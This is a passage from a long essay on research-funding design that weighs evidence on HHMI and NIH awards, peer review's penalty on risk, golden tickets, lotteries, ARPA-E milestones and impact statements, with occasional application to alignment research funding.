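The NIH now has awards that offer some parts of the package without the others. Its Director's Pioneer Award gives a handful of scientists about $700,000 a year for five years, without a detailed project plan and without HHMI's expectation of renewal. An NIH-commissioned evaluation, which Ricón examined alongside the HHMI study, followed 35 Pioneers from 2004 to 2006. The evaluation had better comparison groups than the HHMI study: R01 holders with similar records, R01 holders chosen at random, HHMI investigators, and finalists who had narrowly missed the award. Ninety-four experts also rated the impact and innovation of 1,923 papers, so the result did not depend on citations alone.

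The experts rated the Pioneers' work well above that of the matched R01 holders, with the finalists in between. About three-quarters of the Pioneers scored above a level that only about a quarter of the matched R01 holders reached. HHMI investigators did slightly better than the Pioneers, although the NIH's summary describes the two groups as similar after adjusting for the total support each received. HHMI investigators typically keep their support for about sixteen years, so the small gap hints that five secure years may be enough to get most of the benefit. It's only a hint, because the evaluation period was too short for the slowest projects to produce results.

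Selection remains a problem even when winners are compared with finalists, because the finalists had slightly weaker citation records before the competition and the panel did not choose the winners at random. An earlier report on the programme found that, with other grants or no grant, 80 per cent of unsuccessful applicants went on to do at least part of the work they had proposed, and 24 per cent did all of it. So most of the ideas did not need this award to get started. Of 21 Pioneers interviewed, seven had changed direction from what they proposed and six thought their project had failed, which is roughly what one would hope for from a programme that seeks out risky research.

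The Pioneers produced fewer papers and citations per dollar. Together they published fewer than 300 papers, and Ricón estimates that the same money spent on ordinary R01s would have produced about twice as many. Most sets of R01s costing the same amount would also have earned more citations in total. The most cited Pioneer papers had more citations than the most cited papers from randomly chosen R01s, but the evaluation did not calculate top papers per dollar, which is the figure needed to decide whether the award was worth its cost.

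The Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, or MIRA, comes closer to testing the idea at scale. NIGMS began making these awards in 2016 and aimed to have at least 60 per cent of its comparable grant holders on them by 2025. NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* describes the aim as giving scientists more stability and flexibility, to improve their chances of making important breakthroughs. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) reports an early analysis in which established scientists on MIRA published significantly more papers a year than matched scientists on R01s. The first groups of early-career scientists did too, but the more recent groups, who had had less time, did not. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH, which suggests that the award saved them some time on applications.

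The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility either, because MIRA runs a year longer than NIGMS's R01s and generally pays more, as NIGMS (2024) points out in urging scientists to apply. For early-career scientists, the usual MIRA budget was $250,000 a year, against a median of $210,000 for R01s. MIRA's renewal rate in 2022 was 86.0 per cent, nearly twice that of R01s. The analysis measured papers and citations, so it doesn't show whether MIRA produces more breakthroughs.

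European data give a reason to be wary of all these before-and-after comparisons. The European Research Council gives individual scientists multi-year grants for ambitious projects, and a study summarised by the labour economics institute IZA evaluated them in two ways. When the researchers compared applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off, who should be nearly equal in quality, they found no significant gain in productivity except among early-career physicists. When they compared changes over time among a wider group of applicants, as Azoulay and colleagues did, they found that two of the Council's grant types raised productivity over the following nine years. Both results could be true if the grants help outstanding applicants more than borderline ones. But the second result could also appear if the panels were good at picking people who were about to do well.

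The answer can also depend on which outcome is measured. The NIH employs some scientists directly, and they don't have to apply for project grants. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* compared 1,594 awards to these staff scientists with 97,054 grants to outside researchers between 2009 and 2019. The outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, but the staff scientists produced more research that influenced later clinical work.

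Only random assignment would resolve most of this, and none of these programmes has yet randomly assigned scientists to either long, flexible awards or ordinary project grants. Canada ran a large scheme of similar seven-year grants and then closed it, and Ricón could find no analysis of whether it had improved the science. In Britain, UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) lists a new study by Ohid Yaqub, "People or Projects", that will compare styles of funding.

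### What the scientists still had to explain

Despite the slogan "People, not projects", HHMI did ask what its scientists meant to do. Candidates submitted a research summary of about 3,000 words along with their CV. Ricón compared this with a sample R01 application, which is more than five times as long and much more specific. He guesses that HHMI bases its decisions about 70 per cent on the person and 30 per cent on the project, while the NIH gives 20 per cent weight to the person and 80 per cent to the project. These percentages are impressions, but they describe the two schemes better than the slogan does. HHMI could decline to appoint a talented scientist if it thought their direction was not worth pursuing.

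Judging people well also takes a lot of work. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for over twenty years, told his officers to visit candidates in their laboratories and talk with them informally. He distrusted written references because referees exaggerate, assuming that everyone else does. His remedy was to spend years building a circle of shrewd scientists who would speak frankly about younger colleagues. A funder with few staff and a new field can't easily do that. And the evidence the HHMI panel liked best, a major independent success, exists only for people some way into their careers.

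MIRA applicants don't have to list specific aims, as R01 applicants do, but they still have to explain why their questions matter. ASCB's *MIRA at three years* says that they describe the broad questions they want to explore and why they are the right people to answer them, and that reviewers judge both the importance of the research and the applicant's record. This is close to giving the beginning and end of a theory of change without committing to the steps in between.

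None of these programmes required a full theory of change from some scientists but not others. HHMI relaxed the requirements for a detailed plan of experiments and for renewal. If its award worked, a funder has reason to let scientists change their plans and to give them at least five years before a serious review of results.

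## Do grant reviewers penalise risk, and do longer grants reduce the problem?

The HHMI study left open whether NIH reviewers themselves discourage risk, because the two schemes differed in too many ways. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines renewals within the NIH, using 103,164 cycles of R01 funding from 1980 to 2015 (a cycle runs from one competitive review to the next). The NIH renewed riskier work less often on all four of the paper's measures of risk, which are calculated from the publications each grant produced.

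| Measure of risk | A grant scores high if | Safest tenth, compared with the middle (points) | Riskiest tenth, compared with the middle (points) | Total gap (points) | Gap relative to the middle's renewal rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are far apart | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| Disruptiveness | later papers cite its work without citing the work it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 24.4 |
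| Change of direction | its topics are new to the scientist | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| Standing apart | no other scientist funded through the same panel that year has its topics | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

On the first measure, the NIH renewed about 51 per cent of the safest grants and 42 per cent of the riskiest. On every measure, the safest tenth gained more than the riskiest tenth lost. Most of the gap for disruptiveness comes from higher renewal rates for work that consolidates earlier findings, and the most disruptive grants did better than those just below them. An applicant has the same reason to play safe whether reviewers reward safety or penalise risk.

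The penalty for changing direction was about as large when the original proposal had already departed from the scientist's earlier work. So the NIH's approval of an adventurous plan did not protect the scientist who carried it out. This is a reason to doubt that a written theory of change will make a funder more forgiving at renewal.

### Why novelty did not carry the same penalty

The NIH renewed novel grants more often than others, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a grant as novel if its papers combined topics that had first appeared together in the medical literature within the past three years.

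Azoulay and Greenblatt use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project will work. An immunologist who takes up a fifty-year-old question in genetics takes a risk without doing anything novel. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's hypothesis that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was new and unpopular, but it was fairly simple to test because they could look for the bacterium in patients. Scientists need to appear original, and even a cautious agency has to fund new ideas, so both have reason to prefer novel projects that are unlikely to fail.

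Other studies find a penalty for novelty, and *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews several of them. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Feliciani and colleagues studied ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder. Individual reviewers there scored novel and conventional proposals about equally, but after the panels had met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score. The foundation funded 21.4 per cent of proposals on average, so this reduced their chances by 7 to 9 per cent.

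The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured novelty at different stages. Boudreau and Feliciani measured it in proposals, while Azoulay and Greenblatt measured it in published papers, after the new idea had produced results. Reviewers may well distrust a new idea until it works and then reward it.

### Is the penalty too large?

The NIH study is observational, so it can't prove that risk caused the lower renewal rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for factors including the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution and the review panel, but reviewers may have noticed weaknesses that these controls don't capture. The data also don't distinguish scientists who failed to win renewal from those who never applied.

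The study could also understate the penalty. It covers only projects that had already won a grant and published something, so it misses ideas that reviewers rejected at the outset and projects that failed completely.

Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty for risk may be right, because scientists can be overconfident about their own projects and public agencies have to show politicians steady results. Reviewers may also be forecasting correctly when they mark down a scientist's change of direction. Franzoni and Veugelers cite work by Hill and colleagues, who found that the impact of scientists' research falls steeply the further they move from their earlier work.

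Azoulay and Greenblatt still suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because it is heaviest where reviewers know least. On most measures, it was heavier for scientists on their first R01 and those early in their careers. The penalties for changing direction and standing apart were also heavier in more novel research. When nobody can say how valuable a success would be, a funder can learn more from letting someone try, so the penalty ought to be lighter.

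The other evidence comes from patents. Among grants that the NIH renewed, riskier ones later earned more citations in patents, although for extreme outcomes this reversed after controlling for the first cycle's output. We would expect the higher citations if reviewers held risky work to a higher standard and renewed only the best of it. But the comparison is between averages. If risky projects vary more in quality, the renewed ones could be better on average even if reviewers held all projects to the same standard. The evidence that reviewers penalise risk is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that they penalise it too much is weaker.

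### What gets lost in an average score

Some of the caution may come from the way funders collect and combine reviewers' opinions. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that a reviewer who sees a small chance of a breakthrough often has to give a single low score, the same score a project that is sure to achieve little would get. Scoring the chance of success and the value of success separately would preserve the difference. A theory of change could help, because it separates the likelihood of each step from the value of the final outcome, but only if reviewers don't then reduce the whole chain to one score.

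The NIH also averages its reviewers' scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would do the same. They gave 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants sets of four real project abstracts, each with invented scores from thirty reviewers, and asked them to rank the projects for funding. The researchers cared mostly about the average score, but for a given average they preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. Raising the average by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project, while raising the variance by one standard deviation added 1.8 points.

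The researchers only modestly preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about, but this preference can change the ranking. Two of the projects had the same average score of 6.3, on a scale where 9 was best, and the NIH's method would have put both near the middle of the list. The researchers' preferences would have moved the one reviewers disagreed about more up to the 63rd percentile and the other down to the 44th. Carson and colleagues estimate that using these preferences would change about 5 per cent of funding decisions, or 10 per cent if they came from people working close to the project's subject. Researchers far from the subject gave disagreement almost no weight.

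The preference for projects that divided reviewers weakened when budgets were tight. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects to fund and then had to drop one, and they tended to drop a project that had divided the reviewers. Neither experiment shows that disputed projects turn out better, because participants only stated preferences based on invented scores and nobody carried out the projects.

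### Golden tickets and runners-up

A golden ticket goes further than changing the formula, because it lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 9, 4 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 6. The second has the higher average, but the reviewer who gave the 9 could use a golden ticket to fund the first.

The best-known example is a Danish programme for unusual ideas, described in Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment*. Three members of a 21-person panel review each anonymous application. Every panel member also has one decisive vote, or golden ticket, which gives a proposal the highest priority. The panel recommends about fifty grants a year, so these votes could settle at most about two-fifths of them. According to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*, the White House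 has recommended golden tickets, and the technology directorate of the National Science Foundation is already piloting them.

The usual argument for a golden ticket is that a lone supporter has seen something that the average score hides. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this using papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024 and supposed that the conference could have accepted 10 per cent more papers each year. He compared several ways of choosing the extra papers by how often other researchers cited them over the next two years.

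| How to choose among the rejected papers | Average gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| Highest average score (the runners-up) | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Most support from one reviewer alone, after adjusting for the average | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

The runners-up beat the papers with a lone supporter by 7.75 percentile points, and choosing by lone support did about as well as choosing at random. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The difference in citations was close to zero.

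This is a serious problem for the usual argument, but the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Wang's measure of lone support deliberately removes whatever the average score already predicts. A reviewer with a real golden ticket would probably use it on a favourite, and choosing by the highest single score did nearly as well as choosing the runners-up. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, whereas a lone enthusiast might know something useful when reviewers still have to guess whether the research will work. Wang measured average citations, while the case for golden tickets depends on a few exceptional successes. He could find no citation record for about 30 per cent of the rejected papers.

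A little evidence on runners-up comes from actual grants. Emergency government spending let one NIH institute fund 165 projects that had missed its cut-off. Danthi and colleagues, whose study Wang cites, compared these with 458 projects that had met it and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. For a funder with some extra money, a sensible default is to fund the next projects on its existing list, and to use a golden ticket only if there is reason to think it would do better.

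Other evidence bears on whether a few hostile reviewers sink bold proposals. Carson and colleagues' participants gave very low scores about the same weight as very high ones, and did not especially favour projects that split reviewers into two camps. However, they were looking at scores on a screen and did not have to argue with anyone. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the penalty for novelty appeared only after panels met, and a golden ticket lets a reviewer bypass the meeting. Feliciani and colleagues' simulations suggest that golden tickets would get more novel work funded there, but don't show that the extra projects would be good.

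### Lotteries among fundable proposals

A lottery deals with a different weakness, which is that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. Wang cites a study of 620 grants awarded by an Australian funder, in which Graves and colleagues estimated that 59 per cent would sometimes have missed out if other reviewers had judged them. Funders who draw lots near the cut-off acknowledge this uncertainty and spare reviewers from justifying tiny differences in score, a practice that may work against unusual proposals.

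The Austrian Science Fund has done this since 2019 in a programme called 1000 Ideas. Its board first checks that each anonymous proposal is plausible, then an international jury decides which are good enough to fund, and the final selection is partly random. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation that the fund commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis. Success depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty than it did for the fund's ordinary grants, and the projects' own citations varied more widely. About a quarter of the grant holders said they had failed to achieve their original aims.

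A funder of risky research should hope for a wider spread of results, but a wider spread isn't enough, since more failures would also produce one. The evaluation is more informative about what applicants had to write. They still had to show that the idea was plausible and worth exploring, but they told the evaluators they felt less pressure to present a fully predictable course of research. So a funder can demand less certainty and still ask applicants why the work matters.

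### Would longer grants make researchers bolder?

If review discourages risk, one remedy is to review researchers less often by giving them longer grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 professors at about 150 large American research institutions what they would do with a hypothetical grant, randomly varying its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. From a list of five changes the grant would let them make, the professors chose the two most important. The list included "pursue riskier projects", "increase speed" and expanding their current projects.

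Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but on average had no clear effect on their willingness to take risks. Multiplying a grant's length by about 2.7 raised that willingness by roughly 10 percentage points more among tenured professors, who have permanent jobs, than among other professors. Myers and Tham conclude that longer grants encourage risk-taking only among tenured professors. They suggest that professors without tenure face other evaluations too soon for a few more years of grant money to matter.

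Even for tenured professors, the effect is small. About 59 per cent of the sample had tenure so, by a rough calculation, extending a grant from five years to seven, as HHMI did, would lead about two more tenured professors in every hundred to choose riskier projects. Myers and Tham estimate that realistic changes in grant design have an effect of 1 to 2 percentage points on any of the strategies. They think grant design affects who applies more than it affects what people do with the money.

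The professors also valued a 1 per cent increase in a grant's size almost four times as much as a 1 per cent increase in its length. When Myers and Tham asked them to compare shorter and longer grants, they would give up only about $50,000, from grants that averaged nearly $800,000, for an extra year. With larger grants, they were more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start in new directions.

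The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only 3 per cent of the invited academics completed it. The hypothetical grant was also only part of each professor's funding and changed nothing else about the job. HHMI's scientists, by contrast, received long-term support as part of a larger package, and most probably had tenure or were close to it. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the HHMI study, but it suggests that a funder shouldn't expect HHMI's results from a longer grant alone.

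Many alignment researchers don't have tenure. Some are doctoral students or junior academics, and others work at small non-profits or rely on successive grants. The survey probably applies fairly directly to junior academics, because a university will judge their publications in a few years however long the grant lasts. For independent researchers with no other employer, a five-year grant that pays their salary provides five years of job security, so its length could matter much more to them than it did to the professors.

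Myers and Tham's results on preferences partly support this. Professors who could easily raise money elsewhere, or whose work needed a lot of capital, cared more about a grant's size, while more risk-averse professors cared more about its length. A cautious researcher who needs little equipment and depends on one or two funders should therefore value extra years more than the average professor. But they will still need another grant or job when the award ends, and a long award with a harsh final review may leave them nearly as cautious as before.

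### Does the caution come from review or from short grants?

Nobody has varied both the rules of review and the length of grants in one study, so estimating how much each contributes to conservatism takes some judgement. The renewal gaps at the NIH were 4 to 11 percentage points, while realistic changes in grant design moved professors' stated strategies by only 1 or 2. These figures measure different things, and the renewal gaps may partly reflect differences in quality. Still, they suggest that review contributes more to conservatism than grant length does.

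Review also affects applicants who don't get funded. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of the European Research Council in which junior applicants who were rejected went on to produce less work that was highly novel. Veugelers and colleagues, who ran the study, think they were preparing safer proposals for their next attempt. Longer grants don't help these applicants, and they reduce the number of awards if the funder's budget stays the same.

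Grant length matters mainly because it determines how often researchers face review. A scientist on ten-year grants comes up for renewal half as often as one on five-year grants, but if the same panel applies the same standards, it will still penalise risk at each renewal. Most of the schemes that have changed their selection rules have not lengthened their grants. Villum's grants and the Austrian ones last no more than two years, so their holders soon have to apply for money again, quite possibly to an ordinary panel.

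## When do milestones and early termination help?

A scientist on an NIH grant faces a serious review every four or five years. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, reviews its projects every quarter and can end a project after any review. It still funds many projects that outside experts score poorly, even though such frequent review might be expected to make it cautious. The best argument for its methods is that it can take these risks because it can stop the projects that go wrong.

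### How ARPA-E manages a project

ARPA-E started work in 2009 and is modelled on DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Its central figures are programme directors, scientists or engineers who serve for about three years. In *Building a Culture of Risk Taking* (2023), Jennifer Gerbi of ARPA-E argues that these short terms remove competition for promotion, which lets staff discuss risks frankly.

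A new programme director spends up to eighteen months designing a programme around a technical target. In 2010, one programme's target was an electric-car battery that cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when typical ones cost $800 to $1,200. Outside experts score the proposals, but the director decides which to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. The director and each chosen team then settle on milestones for a project that usually lasts two or three years.

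The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review that Congress required, describes how the director uses the quarterly meetings to revise a team's milestones as well as check them. If the team has missed a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If the team has met every milestone easily, the director may make the later ones harder. The director also rates the project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed major milestones and may not recover).

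| Rating this quarter | Share of all quarters (per cent) | Green next quarter (per cent) | Yellow next quarter (per cent) | Red next quarter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 55 | 78 | 21 | 1 |
| Yellow | 38 | 21 | 71 | 8 |
| Red | 7 | 5 | 29 | 66 |

About a third of red projects had a better rating three months later, so stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended many that were about to improve. ARPA-E doesn't do this. About 39 per cent of its projects had at least one red quarter, but it ended only 25 projects early. The National Academies give the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the share that ended early was either 6 or 11 per cent. Both figures are lower than the 15.5 per cent of investigators whom HHMI dropped at their first review. But ARPA-E is harsher in that its support stops after a few years even if a project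 goes well.

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal records to study how programme directors change projects. Directors often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Most changes were not cuts. In Goldstein and Kearney's earlier figures for the National Academies, the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million, on awards averaging $2.3 million. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted.

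Projects whose budget or timeline the directors had cut were less likely to produce short-term results, such as publications or patents, than other projects that ended up about the same size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive when the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start. The directors may well have been good at spotting weak projects, but the cuts themselves could also have caused the difference by forcing teams to abandon experiments halfway. To separate the two explanations, ARPA-E would have had to choose some struggling projects at random and leave their budgets and timelines unchanged.

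### Did programme directors choose well?

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined the other half of the argument, that ARPA-E takes more risk at the start. Using reviewers' scores for 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, they worked out which proposals would have won in each programme if ARPA-E had funded those with the highest average scores. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent would not have been funded. The figure would have been closer to 69 per cent if directors had ignored the scores, so directors evidently gave them some weight.

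Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose those that reviewers disagreed about. A typical increase in disagreement raised the chance of selection by a modest amount, about 6 percentage points, and the effect was no longer statistically clear once Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews. A preference for proposals with at least one very high score held up better. Directors didn't seem to mind if another reviewer gave such a proposal a very low score, so their discretion worked rather like a golden ticket.

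The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on short-term measures. Goldstein and Kearney made fifteen comparisons, covering publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest such as private investment. Low-scoring projects did statistically significantly worse in two, about as many as chance alone would produce at the looser of the significance levels they used. However, the sample was too small to rule out quite large differences. Low-scoring projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points worse to 9 points better.

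The study also couldn't compare the low-scoring projects that directors chose with the high-scoring ones they passed over, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced. That comparison matters most to a funder. And the data end only six years after ARPA-E opened, far too soon to tell whether any project transformed the energy system.

Neither study measures long-run breakthroughs, and neither compares projects that ARPA-E managed with similar projects that it randomly chose to leave alone. The other evidence has the same limits. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, start-ups that ARPA-E supported later patented at twice the rate of others, but a patent doesn't show that a technology works or is widely used. Goldstein and Kearney, who know the agency's records best, are also not quite outsiders. They began their work as paid consultants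 to the National Academies, and Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

DARPA did not always use strict milestones, though defenders of this style of funding often cite the agency and the internet. *Promises and Challenges of the “ARPA Model”* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes its approach in the 1960s, when it funded the network that became the internet, as issuing broad calls for ideas and betting on the right people. Reviews that could end a project became prominent under two later directors, George Heilmeier in the mid-1970s and Tony Tether from 2001. The internet is therefore evidence for giving talented staff money and freedom, but provides little evidence about whether milestones help.

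### Start many projects and drop most of them

The theoretical case for early termination is clearer. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) models a funder who receives a batch of proposals, roughly estimates the value of each, and starts some of them. Later, the funder can get a better estimate of each project's value and drop the weaker ones to free money for new proposals. It can't observe a project's true value until the project is complete.

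The best policy depends on what the funder wants. To get the highest total value, it should choose a fairly small set of projects at the outset and fund them for their full length. To get the most breakthroughs, which in the model are projects of exceptionally high value, it should start a large number of projects and later drop a high proportion of them. The two aims conflict most when the first estimates are very uncertain but soon become more accurate.

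Vilkkumaa's lecture on the thesis behind this work, *Lectio Praecursoria* (2014), explains why exceptional projects are so hard to pick in advance. The proposals that look best are often ones the funder has overrated, so a sensible funder adjusts every estimate towards the average, and adjusts the most uncertain estimates the most. A strange new idea will then look mediocre at best. Starting many projects gives the funder a chance to find out how good such ideas are, but it also means spending money on projects that the funder later abandons.

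Evidence from companies gives some support for this. In a study of 1,500 German firms, Klingebiel and Rammer found that starting a broad range of projects helped most under uncertainty and when firms could drop the weak ones (cited in Parkkali 2024, *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*).

The obvious reply is that researchers who expect to be dropped won't propose slow projects. This problem led Manso to stress a funder's ability to commit to a long contract. The model does not address it. In Parkkali's extension of the model, every project takes the same time and the same mix of proposals arrives in every period, however readily the funder has dropped earlier projects.

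### When does staging beat a long commitment?

Suppose a funder can pay for 40 years of project work, each project takes four years, and one proposal in ten would lead to a breakthrough if completed. The funder can't tell in advance which proposals will succeed. If it commits to ten projects for four years each, it can expect one breakthrough on average.

Alternatively, the funder could start 22 projects, review them after one year, and finish only the promising ones. It can afford to finish six, since 22 + (6 × 3) = 40. Suppose 80 per cent of future breakthroughs and 20 per cent of other projects look promising after a year. The 22 projects include 2.2 future breakthroughs on average, and 1.76 pass the review, along with about four projects that will achieve little. Staging then produces 76 per cent more breakthroughs for the same money.

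The result depends heavily on that first year.

| What the first-year review can detect | Expected breakthroughs with staging | With ten long commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Most future breakthroughs already look promising | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| Half of the future breakthroughs are slow, and look like ordinary projects after a year | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| As above, but researchers stop proposing the slow ones and offer ordinary projects instead | 0.88 | 1.00 |
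| Early results reveal nothing, so the funder keeps six projects at random | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Staging does better only if the review keeps more than 10/22, or about 45 per cent, of the future breakthroughs. A funder that kept six of the 22 at random would keep 27 per cent of the breakthroughs on average. The review has to do much better than chance, and a funder that can't say why its early results would predict final success has no reason to expect it to.

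The third row shows how much the reply about slow projects matters, because staging keeps its small advantage only as long as people go on proposing slow work. It also assumes that the long-term funder still receives the slow proposals, which is plausible only if researchers believe the funder's commitment is real.

A later review can help. Suppose the slow projects take two years to look as promising as the fast ones. If the funder waits until then to review them, it can start only 16 projects for about the same money, but it can expect 1.28 breakthroughs instead of 1.10. The right review date depends on when results in the field become informative, which for the HHMI scientists was four to five years after appointment.

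Vilkkumaa's lecture uses Mario Capecchi's work on altering genes as an example of a project whose value was almost impossible to estimate beforehand. A funder who started many projects would have been more likely to give Capecchi some money. Whether the work then survived an interim review would have depended on whether it had produced good data by that point.

Early results are often informative in battery research because a team can build a small cell and measure how much energy it stores. Early results can mislead when the measure is only loosely connected to the goal. For example, the scores of Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders kept improving while their usefulness remained unclear.

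The funder also needs honest reports of the results, which are hard to get if only the researchers know how far they have got. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, a theoretical paper on contracts, proposes a soft deadline. If the team has reported no progress by a certain point, the project enters a probationary phase, in which the funder may end it at a random moment unless the team reports progress first. This gives a team that is close to a result a chance to finish, but stops one that is getting nowhere from going on indefinitely. The paper also finds that making it harder for researchers to observe their own progress leaves the funder worse off.

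### When the funder has the theory of change

Applicants to ARPA-E's 2010 battery programme didn't have to work out how a cheaper battery would help the country, because the programme director had already supplied that theory of change. Goldstein and Kearney explain that cheaper batteries were supposed to widen the market for electric cars, which would reduce oil imports and carbon emissions. Reviewers did score each proposal's impact on the agency's mission, but the published target of $250 per kilowatt-hour gave applicants most of the answer. They mainly had to show how their own approach might reach it.

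Under this approach, the funder of the university team that wants to stop models from recognising tests would take responsibility for the later steps. A programme director would talk to testing staff at AI companies, find out what kind of method they could use, and set a target for it. The team would have to explain only why the pattern it is looking for might exist and how it would weaken that pattern, which are the two steps it controls and knows most about. If the method worked, the director could introduce the team to the companies, much as ARPA-E's directors introduce academics to possible commercial partners.

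Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the programme director does most of the exploring in this system. Researchers have less freedom to change direction than they would at HHMI, but directors can try unusual programmes and accept that many of the projects will fail. This partly answers the objection that nobody can predict the uses of a discovery. Researchers don't have to predict them, and a director can fund several competing approaches to the same target without knowing which will work.

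It also means that one person's mistake can affect a whole programme. If car makers had needed something other than cheaper batteries, all the battery teams would have been working towards the wrong target. ARPA-E tries to catch such errors early by having colleagues challenge each proposed programme before it begins, and several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to object. A funder's theory of change can also miss good ideas, so about every three years the agency runs an open competition to fund projects that fit its mission but none of its programmes. Gerbi told Government Matters that this competition helps the agency discover "areas that we had no idea existed", according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

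Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the approach needs a mission with measurable goals and sub-goals, and they rule it out for basic research. They doubt it would suit a large American project to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. The same doubt applies to an alignment programme whose goal is to understand language models. A programme to make models behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test would be a much better fit.

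It also takes a lot of skilled staff. ARPA-E had about fifteen programme directors for a budget of roughly $280 million a year when the National Academies reviewed it. Seventy per cent of projects changed director at least once, and the review found no sign that this harmed them, so a clear target can apparently remain useful after the person who set it leaves.

### The Heilmeier questions

Both DARPA and ARPA-E do ask applicants for something like a short theory of change. While running DARPA in the 1970s, Heilmeier wrote a set of questions to help its officials judge proposed research programmes. In substance, they are:

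- What are you trying to do, in words that anyone can understand?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

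A team can answer these questions in a page or two. The questions about what is new and who cares cover the start and end of a theory of change, but a team can answer them without stating much of the middle, such as who would have to adopt the result and why they would. If a programme has a published target, applicants can answer "who cares?" largely by referring to it. A team has to give milestones to answer the last question, so a funder who wants to know where the research might lead, but doesn't want to tie anyone to dated results, could leave that question out.

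ARPA-E once went further and asked its teams to plan how their technology would reach the market. It assigned each project an adviser and, from 2015, rated the project's progress towards the market every quarter. Young companies, especially those that had grown out of university research, told a National Academies committee that this worked well, but companies with commercial experience got little from it. The committee warned that looking for investors could burden a team that did not yet know whether its early-stage technology worked. It recommended that ARPA-E consider making the full plans optional, while still requiring every team to describe the products that might follow if the research succeeded.

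## What happened when public funders required statements of impact?

ARPA-E's programme directors work out who would use a result and why. In 2009, Britain's public research councils began asking applicants to do this in a two-page plan called Pathways to Impact. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now runs the councils, dropped the requirement on 1 March 2020 after concluding that it rarely led to better funding decisions. This is the closest thing to a large trial of making researchers write theories of change, although the councils asked for less than a full theory and exempted no group of applicants for comparison.

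### What the councils asked for

The University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact* describes the two documents applicants wrote. In an Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters, they stated who outside academia would benefit from the research and how. In the two-page plan, they explained how they would reach those people. According to *Writing about Impact in a RCUK Grant Application*, Bennett's (2014) guide for University of Essex staff, the plan had to cover activities such as workshops and secondments, a timetable with milestones, a way of collecting evidence of impact, the person in charge, and the money needed.

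Such a plan names a user and a way of reaching them but leaves out most of the assumptions. The university team studying test recognition could have named the testing staff at AI companies and promised them a workshop in month eighteen. It would not have had to explain why those staff would have access to a model's internals, or why their managers would accept a delayed release. So the British experience is better evidence about asking researchers to plan for users than about asking them to defend each step.

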